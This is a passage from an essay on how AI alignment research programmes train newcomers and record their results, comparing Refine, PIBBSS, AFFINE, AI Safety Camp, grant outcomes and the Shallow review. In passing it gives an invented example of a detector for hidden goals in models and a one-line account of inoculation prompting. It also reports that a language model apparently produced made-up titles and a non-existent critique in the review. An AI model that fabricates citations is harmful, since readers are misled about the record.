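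Some copying is also tolerable for the field if the mentors differ enough from one another. Kitcher's argument about dividing researchers between methods applies here, because a hundred mentors with twenty agendas spread the field's effort more widely than a hundred newcomers who all choose the question that looks most promising. The mentors will stay this varied only if whoever selects them protects unpopular agendas, so the dispute is important even though it concerns only two mentors.

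### What employers lack

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The resulting 2026 report summarises impressions without counting answers. It sorts researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, "connectors" come up with new agendas, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects.

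Demand for iterators has been strong since at least 2024, when MATS's earlier report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, found that many employers wanted something like 50 more iterators and ten amplifiers to manage them, but only one or two connectors. A programme in which the mentor sets the question is well suited to training iterators, because fellows practise the work that iterators do.

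By the end of 2025, employers still wanted iterators most, but a majority of technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. AI systems were taking over much of the routine work, and some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Experienced engineers got more out of coding agents than beginners because they noticed when the code was badly designed. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years.

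In an apprenticeship, a mentor gives up an hour a week partly because the newcomer does 40 hours of work in return. If an AI agent can do much of that work for a few hundred dollars, as Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments suggest for some tasks, the newcomer has to offer something else, such as catching the agent's mistakes or proposing a better experiment. Mentors may then prefer people who need less teaching.

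Senior researchers are already the main shortage. Employers told MATS that they had money to hire but too few people who could supervise, so they took on only those who could work almost alone. They relied more on recommendations from researchers they trusted than on publications or interviews. They considered research taste the most essential quality and the hardest to develop. They also said a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision.

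When a mentor has chosen the question and corrected the work every week, even a very good paper can't show how the fellow would have managed alone. A longer extension gives better evidence if the fellow chooses more of the direction as it goes on. Some employers suggested four-week work trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. These trials might reveal who fits a particular team, but four weeks is too short for anyone to show that they can find and develop a research question.

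When a reader asked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, its author replied that MATS hadn't formally checked, but he thought the three types still described the field well. The forecast about connectors therefore deserves some caution, since employers who say they want people with new agendas may still hire candidates who can start immediately on the employer's existing agenda.

A small group with a willing mentor can practise choosing research questions as well as answering them. It might spend the first six weeks working on the mentor's question to learn what good work looks like. For the next project, each member would write down which of several questions they would choose and what they expect to find, before the mentor gives an opinion. Where the mentor disagrees with a member's choice, the mentor would explain why, and the group would run a short trial of one question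 the mentor would have rejected. After a few rounds, the members would have a written record of when their judgement had been better than the mentor's.

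## Programmes in which participants find their own questions

Some organisers don't want newcomers to start from a mentor's question, because they suspect that the mentors' agendas may all be wrong. If every mentor shares a mistaken assumption, having more apprentices working on those mentors' questions won't correct it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has ten agendas which all assume that small models misbehave in the same way as large ones. There is a 60% chance that this is true, and if it is, a 90% chance that at least one of the ten will work, so the field has a 54% chance of success. An eleventh agenda with the same assumption might raise the 90% to 91%, which adds 0.6 percentage points to the field's chance. An agenda that doesn't need the assumption and has only a 5% chance of working adds 2.3 points. But it is far from obvious that a newcomer can come up with such an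 agenda in a few months.

### Refine

Refine was the most direct attempt to find out. Adam Shimi, a researcher at Conjecture, ran it from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on long-term risks. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that none of the existing approaches looked like a full solution, and that difficult discoveries tend to come from many partial attempts rather than one genius.

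He blamed the shortage of new approaches on three things. Newcomers learned the field from established researchers and absorbed their view of what kind of problem alignment was. Many believed they had to read all the earlier work, or master mathematics and machine learning, before they could start. People who started alone got almost no feedback because they didn't know anyone to ask.

Refine paid five people to work on their own ideas for three months. Shimi chose them mainly for persistence and access to unusual ideas, and put less weight on how well they already understood alignment. The plan was to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers know what they claim to know, then ten weeks repeating a cycle. A participant would develop an idea, then discuss with Shimi what it assumed, which parts were interesting and where it failed. If they saw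 a way to take it further, the participant would work on the questions the discussion had raised. If they didn't, or if the idea proved irrelevant or less urgent than others, the participant would write something about it and begin again.

Shimi wanted to be a generalist mentor who could find merits and faults in almost any approach, instead of training people in one agenda. He also planned to judge participants only when he selected them and after the programme ended, because he thought constant evaluation would make them anxious.

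The five were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two of them knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Together they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some on Refine's blog post days.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, written a few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi scored its results 0 out of 5 against the goal of creating researchers with radically different agendas. He reported that two participants were pursuing their own research directions, but that these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing a direction, one had found a neglected opportunity to help build the field, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

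Shimi was pleased with much of the rest. All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, but others were less impressed, and some of the participants had worked in alignment before. Five established researchers, including Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, had agreed in advance to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. Their judgements would have been better evidence than Shimi's own impression, but his review doesn't report what each of them concluded.

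#### Shimi's explanation

Shimi blamed the failure on recruitment, selection and teaching. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that most alignment researchers already came from. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he thought there was no chance of ending up with, say, a linguist or a sociologist.

He thought he should have insisted much more strongly on four traits when selecting from them: wanting to work on conceptual alignment straight away, coping with the emotional and financial strain of independent research, generating their own ideas, and noticing and correcting their mistakes. Most of the five participants did well on most of these, but everyone fell short on at least one.

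Shimi taught mostly by giving feedback and discussing two ideas he was developing. He later thought he should have started with a broad tour of existing research, explicit exercises, and an effort to find as many gaps as possible in participants' understanding of the problem. He had wanted the programme to protect participants from the assumptions of established mentors, but the participants read posts by five such researchers before they arrived and then spent much of the teaching time on their only mentor's ideas. More teaching might have improved their work without making it more unusual.

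Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, which leaves them to work out what would solve alignment. He thought that might be sensible if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas of his own, but he had a plan for studying the problem and thought other people were better than he was at running programmes. He announced no further cohorts.

#### Whether the test was fair

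Another researcher later called it harsh to judge Refine only by whether it produced genuinely new directions. On this view, even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce one, and the most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. Three months was also clearly too short.

A simple calculation supports the first part of this reply. If each participant had a 10% chance of starting a radically different agenda, a cohort of five would produce none 59% of the time. With a 20% chance each, it would still produce none about a third of the time. Zero out of five is strong evidence only against a success rate of around half or more, which nobody should have expected. At a 10% rate, Shimi would have needed 29 participants, or about six cohorts, for a 95% chance of at least one success.

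Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the programme, because Shimi chose the three-month length himself. Even after Scott Garrabrant had made his question precise, his group needed about six months to find an algorithm that passed the Benford test. A funder who wants new agendas should probably pay for at least a year, although participants would lose more time if a longer programme turned out not to be worthwhile.

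#### What the five did afterwards

Nobody appears to have published a systematic follow-up of the five, but some of their later work is public. In 2023, Leake started Orthogonal, a small organisation for theoretical alignment research, and Gietelink Oldenziel was part of the team that launched Timaeus. Linsefors was mentoring at the AFFINE seminar by 2026.

These careers suggest a better outcome than Shimi's tally from late 2022, particularly if Timaeus's use of singular learning theory counts as a new approach. But they are weak evidence that Refine worked, because Gietelink Oldenziel's three months there were followed by a year of other influences, and MATS also counts Timaeus among its successes. At the least, a few weeks after a programme ends is too early to conclude that it has produced no new agendas.

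### PIBBSS

The 2022 summer fellowship run by PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) comes close to testing Shimi's complaint about recruitment. Its organisers looked for researchers from other sciences. The 20 fellows included roughly five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four people from physics or complex systems, three biologists and two economists. They spent 12 weeks on projects that connected their own subjects to alignment, with 14 alignment researchers as mentors.

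Fellows therefore had more guidance than participants in Refine. But they had knowledge that their mentors lacked, so the mentors could not just assign them the next experiment in an existing agenda. A six-week reading group introduced them to risks from AI before the fellowship began.

PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. The work that most excited the organisers included a study of how brains shape their own rewards and another of how easily future AI systems might corrupt people's judgement. They also believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment beforehand. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey said the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

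These are the organisers' own judgements, and "interesting progress" is a much lower bar than a radically different agenda. Still, the fellowship shows that physicists, philosophers and neuroscientists will apply. It had much less success attracting legal and political theorists and other theoretical social scientists, whom Shimi had also failed to reach. Fellows with little research experience struggled more and would have benefited from more structure, so the organisers planned to be more cautious about admitting them. A group of beginners who hope to find their own question may have the same difficulty.

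The main disappointment was that fellows wrote up too little of their progress for others to read. The organisers thought this was partly because fellows with academic careers preferred to aim for papers, which take longer than forum posts. For the next fellowship, they planned to give people more help with writing up their work sooner and more often.

### AFFINE

AFFINE's organisers took almost the opposite view. They held a month-long seminar in a Czech château in spring 2026 and did not ask participants for any research output.

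*One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), AFFINE's funding proposal for a seminar, says the organisers did not expect novel and promising results within a month. They wanted participants to understand the problem well enough to make a serious attempt at it later, explain it to governments, or start organisations. A private donor covered the seminar's budget of about $180,000. With up to $1.6 million in all, the organisers would also have funded around ten of the most promising participants for another eleven months.

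Thirty people took part. Most had some scientific or technical background, but their knowledge of alignment varied. Mentors, including Abram Demski, Richard Ngo and Linsefors, gave talks and met participants individually, but participants learned mostly from one another. An app collected reading material and let people mark the topics they could explain, so others could find a teacher and arrange a session. The organisers thought peer teaching would spread expertise further than a few mentors could, and that people have to rethink an idea to teach it. They also worried that a newcomer with a single mentor would learn to wait for directions.

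Participants found it hard to believe that nobody would judge their output. AFFINE's organisers say they tried to work out what the staff secretly wanted and provide it. A participant commented on AFFINE's retrospective that the organisers called everybody together halfway through and told them to stop, because they were focusing far too much on producing presentable work. The organisers say it eventually helped to state plainly that participants were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could make significant headway on in a month.

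The participants' suspicion was reasonable, because the proposal had mentioned choosing about ten of them for a funded year, and people who might be competing for a place will wonder how the organisers plan to choose. Shimi's rule against judging people during the programme could have had the same problem. A programme that wants to remove this pressure might award later funding by lottery, or leave the decision to people who weren't there.

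#### Results so far

A month after the seminar, participants rated their willingness to recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average. They rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, though after one month the productivity rating was a forecast. They were still in contact with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. The retrospective doesn't give a response rate.

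Some participants wanted to work in governance or public communication, which the organisers at first saw as a flaw in a theory seminar. They changed their minds when these participants said the seminar had been more useful to them than events designed for governance. That may be a benefit, but it gives little evidence about whether the seminar helps anyone find a research question.

Before the seminar, Johannes Mayer, an alignment researcher who later mentored there, objected that the organisers had no model of how people become good at alignment research. When teaching, he had found it hardest to get people to seriously attempt the hard parts of the problem. They would switch to an easier question or study linear algebra, where they knew how to proceed. Mateusz Bagiński, who created the programme, replied that people first need to know which lines of thought predictably fail. He said participants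 who went on to the longer fellowship would then have eleven months to acquire research skills, though he didn't expect most of them to succeed.

His reply makes the fellowship essential to the plan, but so far only the seminar has taken place. In a later funding request, AFFINE's organisers said they had scheduled a second seminar for January, still wanted to start a longer fellowship, and had yet to follow up with the first participants. Those follow-ups should ask what question each person is working on and whether anyone else has used the work, because a second round of ratings would add little.

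#### Do short programmes force people to accept a frame too early?

AFFINE's organisers did not ask for output because, they argue, nobody can reliably produce clear results in a few months in an unsettled field without accepting a frame too soon. They use "frame" to mean a way of stating the problem that determines which questions make sense. Funders and employers reward clear results, so newcomers who might have done foundational work end up on easier problems that matter less. The organisers also expect AI to improve faster at research within a frame than at finding one, which would make people who can find the right questions more valuable.

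Refine fits this argument fairly well. Its participants published often, and Shimi didn't think any of them had a radically different agenda by the end. But he had recruited from a narrow pool, which could explain the lack of radically different agendas even if pressure to publish had no effect.

PIBBSS fits AFFINE's argument less well. Its fellows produced little readable output, though the organisers thought many of them had made progress. If the organisers were right, more frequent writing would have captured ideas the fellows already had without pushing them into a frame. Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI fits the argument least. Its members had most of a year and little pressure to publish, but they still struggled to turn their confusion into problems they could work on. Removing deadlines may give people time to find a frame, but it isn't enough on its own.

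Accepting a frame also need not be as much of a commitment as the argument implies. Jeremy Gillen, on the same team, accepted a very specific frame in his toy model of an agent. He learned from its faults and could abandon it, losing only time. That would have been harder if he had just presented the model to future employers as his research agenda. Being judged on an idea early is probably more dangerous than writing it down early.

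A programme can ask for writing that doesn't require a settled framing of the problem. For example, each participant could write two pages on the question that confuses them most, the two best attempts to make it precise, and why each attempt failed. This gives others a readable record, and participants can write it honestly while still confused.

AFFINE could test its argument at a future seminar by randomly choosing half of the participants to write such a statement at the end of the month. A year later, readers who didn't know who had written a statement would judge how far each person's question had developed and whether it was still a variation on a familiar one. With fifteen people in each half, the test would detect only a very large difference, so the organisers would need to repeat it over several seminars.

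### The Moonshot Alignment Program

AI Plans, a small alignment group, asked for results much sooner in its Moonshot Alignment Program, scheduled for five weeks in August and September 2025. In *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*, the group invited people to join teams of three to five and look for methods that would make even a superintelligent system do what people want. Four tracks covered the theory of agents, its application, ideas from neuroscience, and better ways of training models on human preferences. A fifth was open to any original idea.

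Participants in the Moonshot Alignment Program only had to commit ten hours a week. Each team was supposed to have at least one working implementation by the end of the third week, according to the programme's *How is the program structured*. That gave each person about 30 hours to choose a direction, form a plan and build something. The programme fits AFFINE's description of premature framing very closely, but too few people took part for it to be much of a test.

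The programme described in *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* had 298 sign-ups, but only about 15 people took part. About half of the applicants had doctorates. The organiser says the programme began two weeks late and was badly disorganised.

The first 300 applicants were promised personal feedback. The organiser had planned to delegate this to teammates with more technical knowledge, but the work also required good communication, an understanding of what alignment research involves and several free hours a day, and only the organiser had all three. At 15 minutes per application, 298 replies would take about 75 hours. A teammate had also built software to rank the applicants, and the team spent several days fixing it before deciding that it was faster to rank them by hand.

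The other reason was that the research guides, which were meant to summarise the current methods and obstacles in each track, weren't ready in time. They needed far more reading and mathematics than anyone on the team had expected.

Asking whether these failures would also have damaged a programme in which mentors set the questions helps separate them from the idea behind the programme. The promise of feedback would have delayed any programme with 298 applicants and one person able to reply. As a reader of the post-mortem suggested, the organiser could have started on time and either dropped the feedback to rejected applicants or sent it a month after the programme. The organiser now plans to offer feedback to far fewer people and to allow at least three months for preparation.

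In an apprenticeship, the mentor already knows the literature and what has failed, but when participants choose their own questions, somebody first has to give them a usable picture of the field. In an unsettled field, that is almost a research project in itself. The organiser would begin with a reading list and ask experienced researchers for help earlier, which seems sensible. Shimi's narrow recruitment was likewise a problem for Refine's aim in particular, because an apprenticeship can work well with people who think alike.

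It's also unclear how many participants the programme lost because of the delay. To sign up, applicants needed to give little more than a CV and an estimate of how likely they were to find ten hours a week. If those estimates averaged 30%, the organiser should have expected about 90 participants, and the delay and disorganisation would explain much of the shortfall. If they averaged 10%, most of the 298 who signed up were unlikely to take part even without the delay. Neither account of the programme gives the average, or describes any research by the 15 who took part. The main gains the organiser reports are personal, such as learning more about alignment and meeting senior researchers, two of whom joined the team or agreed to join.

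### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has run for much longer and has a better assessment of its results. It puts people interested in AI safety into project teams, usually with a more experienced researcher. Teams have had more freedom to choose their question in some editions than in others. Shimi, who helped with the 2022 edition, thought it was closer to an apprenticeship and therefore no more likely than MATS to produce new approaches.

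The camp's organisers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research. Holton and Yagudin checked what 101 participants in three online editions had gone on to do. Of these, 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field and might have moved into safety research anyway. Excluding them left eight people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

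Only 24 of the 249 participants replied to a survey for the same assessment. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them started in alignment research, which is 17% of those who replied but only 1.6% of all participants. Looking people up avoids the problem of non-response, and Holton and Yagudin sensibly put more weight on the 7.9% figure from that method. They estimated with 70% confidence that future camps would turn 5–10% of participants into researchers who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field. The 7.9% figure is based on eight cases out of 101, so its 95% interval from chance alone is about 4% to 15%.

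From this they calculated a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund was paying about $53,000 a year to people training themselves for the field. The camp looks like good value on these figures, but its graduates may also need such a grant before they can do research alone.

The assessment had no comparison group of applicants who didn't attend, so nobody knows how many of the eight would have published anyway. Arb's two directors were alumni of the camp, and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft, although Sam Holton investigated independently. He had expected almost everyone to be already entering the field, and was surprised by how many people seemed to owe their position to the camp.

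None of this convinced enough funders at the time. In early 2024, when 130 people were working on 26 projects, AI Safety Camp's organisers warned that the edition might be the last. One person who replied to their appeal thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to refuse, and asked whether anybody had written the case against the camp.

The assessment didn't measure how many of the camp's alumni start new research agendas, which a funder who wants new research questions would need to know. Holton and Yagudin counted people and publications, and said they couldn't judge the quality of the research. They counted an alumnus who now runs experiments on somebody else's agenda the same as one who starts a new agenda. The camp's organisers list two founders of Apollo Research among its alumni, but MATS also claims Apollo as a success.

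### Researchers with a grant and no programme

A researcher with an idea can also apply for a grant and work alone. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviews the outcomes of 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in late 2018 and early 2019. Many were speculative grants to individuals. The review sorts the 23 grants as follows.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
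| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He describes this as a success rate of 30–40%, which disappointed him a little, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. If grants that did as well as expected count as successes, the rate in his table is higher, at 11 of 23 grants (48%), which received 41% of the money. If all six grants in the last row also succeeded, the rate would be 74%.

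Those six matter because Sempere relied on brief online searches and at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some grants, he found that several people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to follow. Exploratory research is especially likely to produce such work, so judging it by a quick search probably underrates it. Sempere also left out five grants because of conflicts of interest, and not all of the others were for research. One paid for videos about alignment and another for a community centre in Moscow.

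Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. Those who pursued research directions mostly did well too, and those who did not do well seemed to have had vaguer plans. Sempere admitted that he might be calling a plan vague because he knew it had failed. He suggested that people could pursue a direction unpaid, show that they can do it, and then get money to continue, but noted that this has trade-offs. One is that it favours people who can afford to work for nothing.

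Shimi hoped to produce more researchers like John Wentworth, who followed a similar path. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, *May 2021* (2021), lists $35,000 for Wentworth to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. The fund's managers said his earlier work had influenced leading researchers. Wentworth had found his own questions before he applied, whereas Refine tried to help people find theirs.

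Independent work can also grow into an agenda at a large company. The Long-Term Future Fund (2024) believes that Anthropic hired some independent researchers to continue the work on sparse autoencoders that the fund had paid them to do. Funders tend to remember such cases, so Sempere's less flattering sample gives a better idea of how a typical grant turns out.

### How the programmes compare

The results in this table come from such different measures that nobody should use them to rank the programmes.

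| Programme | Goal | Length | Who chose the question | Measured result | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | Researchers with radically different agendas | 3 months | Participants | 0 of 5, by the organiser's count; about 25 posts | A tally a few weeks after the end |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | Insights from other sciences | 12 weeks, after a 6-week reading group | Fellows, with an alignment mentor | 6–10 of 20 made interesting progress, by the organisers' judgement | Organisers' review, with a survey of mentors |
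| Moonshot, 2025 | Alignment methods that would work for superintelligence | 5 weeks, part time | Teams, within four tracks or an open one | About 15 participants from 298 sign-ups | Organiser's post-mortem, with no research results |
| AFFINE, 2026 | A deep understanding of the problem | 1 month | Participants | Average self-ratings of 8 to 9.1 out of 10 | Survey after one month; more planned |
| AI Safety Camp, three online editions | New people in safety research | A few weeks | Varied by edition | 8 of 101 plausibly changed career because of it | Search of publication records by outside assessors |
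| Long-Term Future Fund grants, 2018–19 | Varied by grant | Varied by grant | Grantees | 11 of 23 did at least as well as expected; 6 unclear | Brief online search at least two years later |

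## Publishing results, failures and abandoned agendas

About 15 people took part in the Moonshot Alignment Program, but nobody appears to have published what they tried. Some of their ideas probably failed for good reasons, and the next team with the same ideas will have to rediscover those reasons.

A page or two written in the last week of a dropped project can determine whether it counts as progress or wasted effort. Suppose two groups each spend three weeks on the same detector for hidden goals, which turns out to measure prompt length in both cases. The first group publishes its numbers and explains the fault. The second tells a few friends that "detectors don't work on new models". A newcomer who reads the first group's note can fix the prompts and try again within days, while one who hears only the second group's verdict may avoid a promising idea for years. The second group's work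 benefits only its own members, who may have learned a skill they can use in their next project.

### What a useful record contains

A useful record lets an outsider learn what the group wanted to find out, what it tried, why it stopped, and what would make the work worth resuming.

When writing up an abandoned direction, groups need to take the most care in explaining why they stopped. They often call a direction "intractable" when they have a more specific reason, which the next researcher needs to know. If the idea failed a fair test, that researcher should probably not pursue it. If the money ran out or the only statistician left, they could resume the work immediately. If a mentor thought the work was irrelevant, someone with a different view of alignment may reasonably disagree.

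A record of the detector project might look like this (the details are invented):

- Question: can a detector that reads a small model's internal activity tell whether the model has a hidden goal, when the detector has never seen that model before?
- Tried: trained twelve copies of one open model, six of them with a hidden goal. Built the detector on eight copies and tested it on the other four. It was right 71% of the time, and a linear probe was right 74% of the time. Repeat runs differed by up to 4 points.
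- Stopped: after three weeks, at the limit set in advance. Prompts for the hidden-goal models were longer on average, and with lengths matched both methods fell to about 55%, close to guessing. This doesn't show that hidden goals leave no trace, because all twelve models came from the same starting point and four is a small test set.
- Reopen if: somebody has at least 30 models from several starting points, or publishes a detector that works on models it wasn't built on.
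- Materials: prompts, settings and all runs, including the failed ones, are in the shared folder. Write to the named member before reusing the models.

A researcher could write up a failed experiment in an hour or two while they still remember the settings. It is easy to leave out what the result doesn't show, but a published failure can mislead a field for decades, as the 1954 study of stomach ulcers did. When Google DeepMind's researchers published their negative results on sparse autoencoders, they also said what might lead them to return to the method.

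A note also has to reach the people who need it. Suppose it would spare a group of three people four weeks of repeated work, or 60 working days in total. If there is a 20% chance that another group will try the same thing, and a 25% chance that it will find the note first, the note saves three days on average (0.2 × 0.25 × 60), which justifies even a full day of writing. If the chance of finding the note is only 5%, the average saving falls to 0.6 days, and a day of writing is worthwhile only if the group that writes the note expects to use it too. Much of the note's value therefore depends on whether the field has an index.

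### Three years of the *Shallow review*

The *Shallow review*, a yearly list of research agendas that Arb Research now compiles, is the nearest thing alignment has to an index. When the first edition came out in 2023, its editors complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that almost nothing preserved what people had already learned. They said there was no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed, what relates to what". One editor, who had entered the field five years earlier, thought the active agendas had changed completely since then.

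Readers can follow the agendas from that first list through *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) to see how much of this the review has fixed. The table covers every entry in the 2023 theory chapter that had four or fewer full-time people by the editors' rough estimate. That chapter is the best place to look for exploratory work, because the editors describe theory as "figuring out what we need to figure out".

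| Agenda in 2023 | Staff in 2023 | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 2 | Listed | Listed |
| Natural abstractions (whether different minds learn similar concepts) | 2 | Listed | Listed |
| Behaviour alignment theory (formal predictions about powerful AI) | 3 | Listed | Listed |
| Provably safe systems | 1 | Within "Guaranteed safe AI" | Within "Guaranteed-Safe AI" |
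| Hierarchical agency (how agents combine into larger agents) | 4 | Listed | No heading; its leader appears under theory for aligning multiple AIs |
| Shard theory (AI systems as bundles of competing influences) | 4 | Listed as its descendants | No heading |
| QACI (a fully mathematical goal for an AI) | 3 | Listed | No heading |
| Boundaries (formal limits between an agent and its surroundings) | 1 | Listed | No heading |
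| The team that Nate Soares mentored | 2 | No heading | No heading |
| A formal account of disempowerment | 2 | No heading | No heading |
| Performative prediction (forecasts that change what they forecast) | 1 | No heading | No heading |

Three of the eleven agendas kept their own heading for all three years, two moved under wider headings, and six had no heading by 2025. The agendas that lost their headings did not necessarily end. Arb Research reorganised the 2025 list to group agendas more by type of solution and less by the people who lead them, which makes it harder for a one-person agenda to keep a heading. For example, shard theory is no longer named, but Alex Turner, one of the two people who developed it, is listed in 2025 under inoculation prompting. This method asks a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. The editors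 had already noted in 2024 that shard theory was turning into experimental work on machine learning.

The Soares-mentored team definitely ended, and its members published the long dialogue that explains why, which the 2023 edition listed as the team's only output. For QACI, boundaries, disempowerment and performative prediction, a newcomer can't tell from the missing headings whether the idea failed, the money ran out or the researcher found a better question. QACI's author, Tamsin Leake, was one of Refine's five participants, so QACI is one of the few agendas that someone evaluating Refine would most want to follow.

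Some agendas outside the table show how a list like this can mislead, though these examples were chosen to illustrate the problem and don't show how common it is. Steve Byrnes works alone on how the brain produces social and moral instincts, and whether AI systems could have something similar. The 2023 edition called this "Social-instinct AGI". The 2024 edition left it out until a reader pointed out the omission and the editors restored it. In 2025 it appears as "Brainlike-AGI Safety". Byrnes worked on the same question throughout, but anyone who compared only the headings would have thought that one agenda had ended and another had begun. Alex Altair's project first appeared in 2024 under his own name, and the editors changed this to "Dovetail research" after a comment gave the new name.

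Changes at two small groups are better documented. Cadenza's entry in the 2024 edition mentions that the group had moved from concept-based interpretability to detecting dishonesty in language models, so readers could understand why the 2025 edition dropped its heading and listed it under lie detectors. The Alignment of Complex Systems group had about four people and $300,000 for studying how language models interact. In 2024 the editors moved that work to a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, but the entry doesn't explain why it ended.

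The editors could record why agendas stopped with little extra work. Arb Research already contacts people from most of the agendas that seem inactive to ask about work it may have missed. It could also ask why they stopped and what would make them start again. The list has grown from roughly 200 links in 2023 to about 800, and the editors have talked about updating it continuously instead of once a year. That would make it easier to ask people while they still remember.

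However, an agenda has to get on the list before anyone can record its end. The 2024 editors say that organising the list by agenda leaves out "anything which doesn't have a manifesto", so a group that spends six months looking for a question and then breaks up will usually not appear. Large lists also contain errors. A reader from AE Studio found that all three of the company's outputs in the 2025 edition had correct links but made-up titles, and that a listed critique of its work didn't exist. The reader suspected that a language model was responsible. The editors had used models for simple tasks and checked the results, but evidently missed some mistakes. A small group would do better to write its own record and ask the editors to link to it.

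### Leverage Research

Outsiders could learn far less about the work of Leverage Research than about any of these agendas. The small organisation began in 2011 with the aim of making the world much better, and it became best known for trying to understand how people think so that they could become more capable. Its members lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland. They studied psychology for years but published little of what they found. The original project broke up in 2019, although parts of it continued, including a coaching organisation and a smaller Leverage that studies how sciences begin.

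Leverage published at first. In January 2012 its founder, Geoff Anders, invited people to read a paper on Connection Theory, the group's theory of the mind. Readers were sceptical. One critic wrote that year that the evidence was weak and that the theory conflicted with much of what psychologists already knew. Leverage removed the paper when it redesigned its website in 2013, and in 2014 a staff member told another critic that the paper was obsolete. In 2016 the organisation asked the Internet Archive to exclude its site, so that people would focus on the new material. As a result, outsiders who want to know what Leverage believed in 2012, and why it changed its mind, have to rely mostly on other people's accounts.

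#### The defence

Cathleen, Leverage's former head of operations, published a long defence of the project in December 2021. She said the work moved so fast that only people closely involved could keep up. She accepted that it could look like delusion from outside, and sometimes from inside, but called it "intentional and managed theoretical exploration". Many members came away believing they had accurate and groundbreaking theories of how minds work and how life shapes a personality.

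Larissa, who took over Leverage's communications in 2019, had given a similar explanation. The researchers wanted to cover many areas quickly and concentrate on the most promising, and explaining results took time away from research. Some work also seemed dangerous to share. But she conceded that the lack of early effort had made the work harder to explain later, because by then each new idea depended on many others that outsiders had never seen.

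#### Kaufman's analysis

Jeff Kaufman knew several of the founders through meetups in Boston and had visited the Oakland house for an evening in 2014. He read the Connection Theory paper and four later reports, and found nothing in them to support the claims of deep discoveries. He thought the most likely explanation was that the discoveries weren't as deep as members described.

Kaufman attributes the failure to the researchers' isolation rather than to poor thinking. After their first paper had a cool reception, he says, they stopped treating publication as a source of useful criticism. Living together, they developed their own vocabulary and methods, and soon felt that outsiders lacked the background to judge them. Without outside criticism, they couldn't tell which of their ideas were new or valuable, so they spent years on work that wasn't. He thinks this often happens to people without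 good feedback loops, and it is one reason he doubts a lot of AI safety research.

He sent Leverage a draft, which led to three weeks of emails totalling more than 10,000 words. Leverage's staff corrected several errors but still disagreed with his conclusion.

The four reports were Leverage's main release of its earlier work. Anders published them between December 2020 and October 2021, three on consensus and one on intelligence amplification. In April 2022 the organisation added a paper on what it calls intention research, and a report of an inquiry into members' experiences. (Former members have disagreed publicly about how the group treated people, which is a separate question from whether its theories were right.)

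Kaufman's argument relies on Leverage's silence, which is usually weak evidence because a group with real discoveries and no time to write would look much the same from outside as a group with none. The silence becomes stronger evidence with time, since a group with a major discovery has a strong reason to describe at least one example well, and Leverage has had years to do that since the original project ended. The speed that Cathleen describes fits either view. The participants' belief in their work doesn't settle the question either, because Kaufman's explanation also predicts it.

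Kaufman has bet Anders $100 that no Leverage paper based mainly on research from before 2019 will have at least 100 citations by October 2032 from people who never worked at Leverage. The loser will give the money to a charity the winner chooses. The bet measures outside use, the first sign of durable progress, but it could miss a correct theory that Leverage explained badly or published too late for anyone to care.

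A small alignment group could run a much quicker version. Every three months, it could ask a competent person who has never worked with the group to explain one of its results and say whether it is new. If that person needs a week of preparation to follow the result, the group has fallen behind on its writing and should catch up before building more on that idea. Regular public writing would also help, provided somebody outside the group reads it.

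### MIRI's policy of not publishing by default

In November 2018, Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

MIRI's researchers wanted to understand how reasoning and the pursuit of goals work, well enough to build an AI system that people could direct. The main argument for withholding their results was that the same understanding might help somebody else build a powerful system that nobody could direct. If that system arrived before researchers knew how to align it, publishing would have done more harm than good. Withholding a result can also be reversed later, unlike publishing it.

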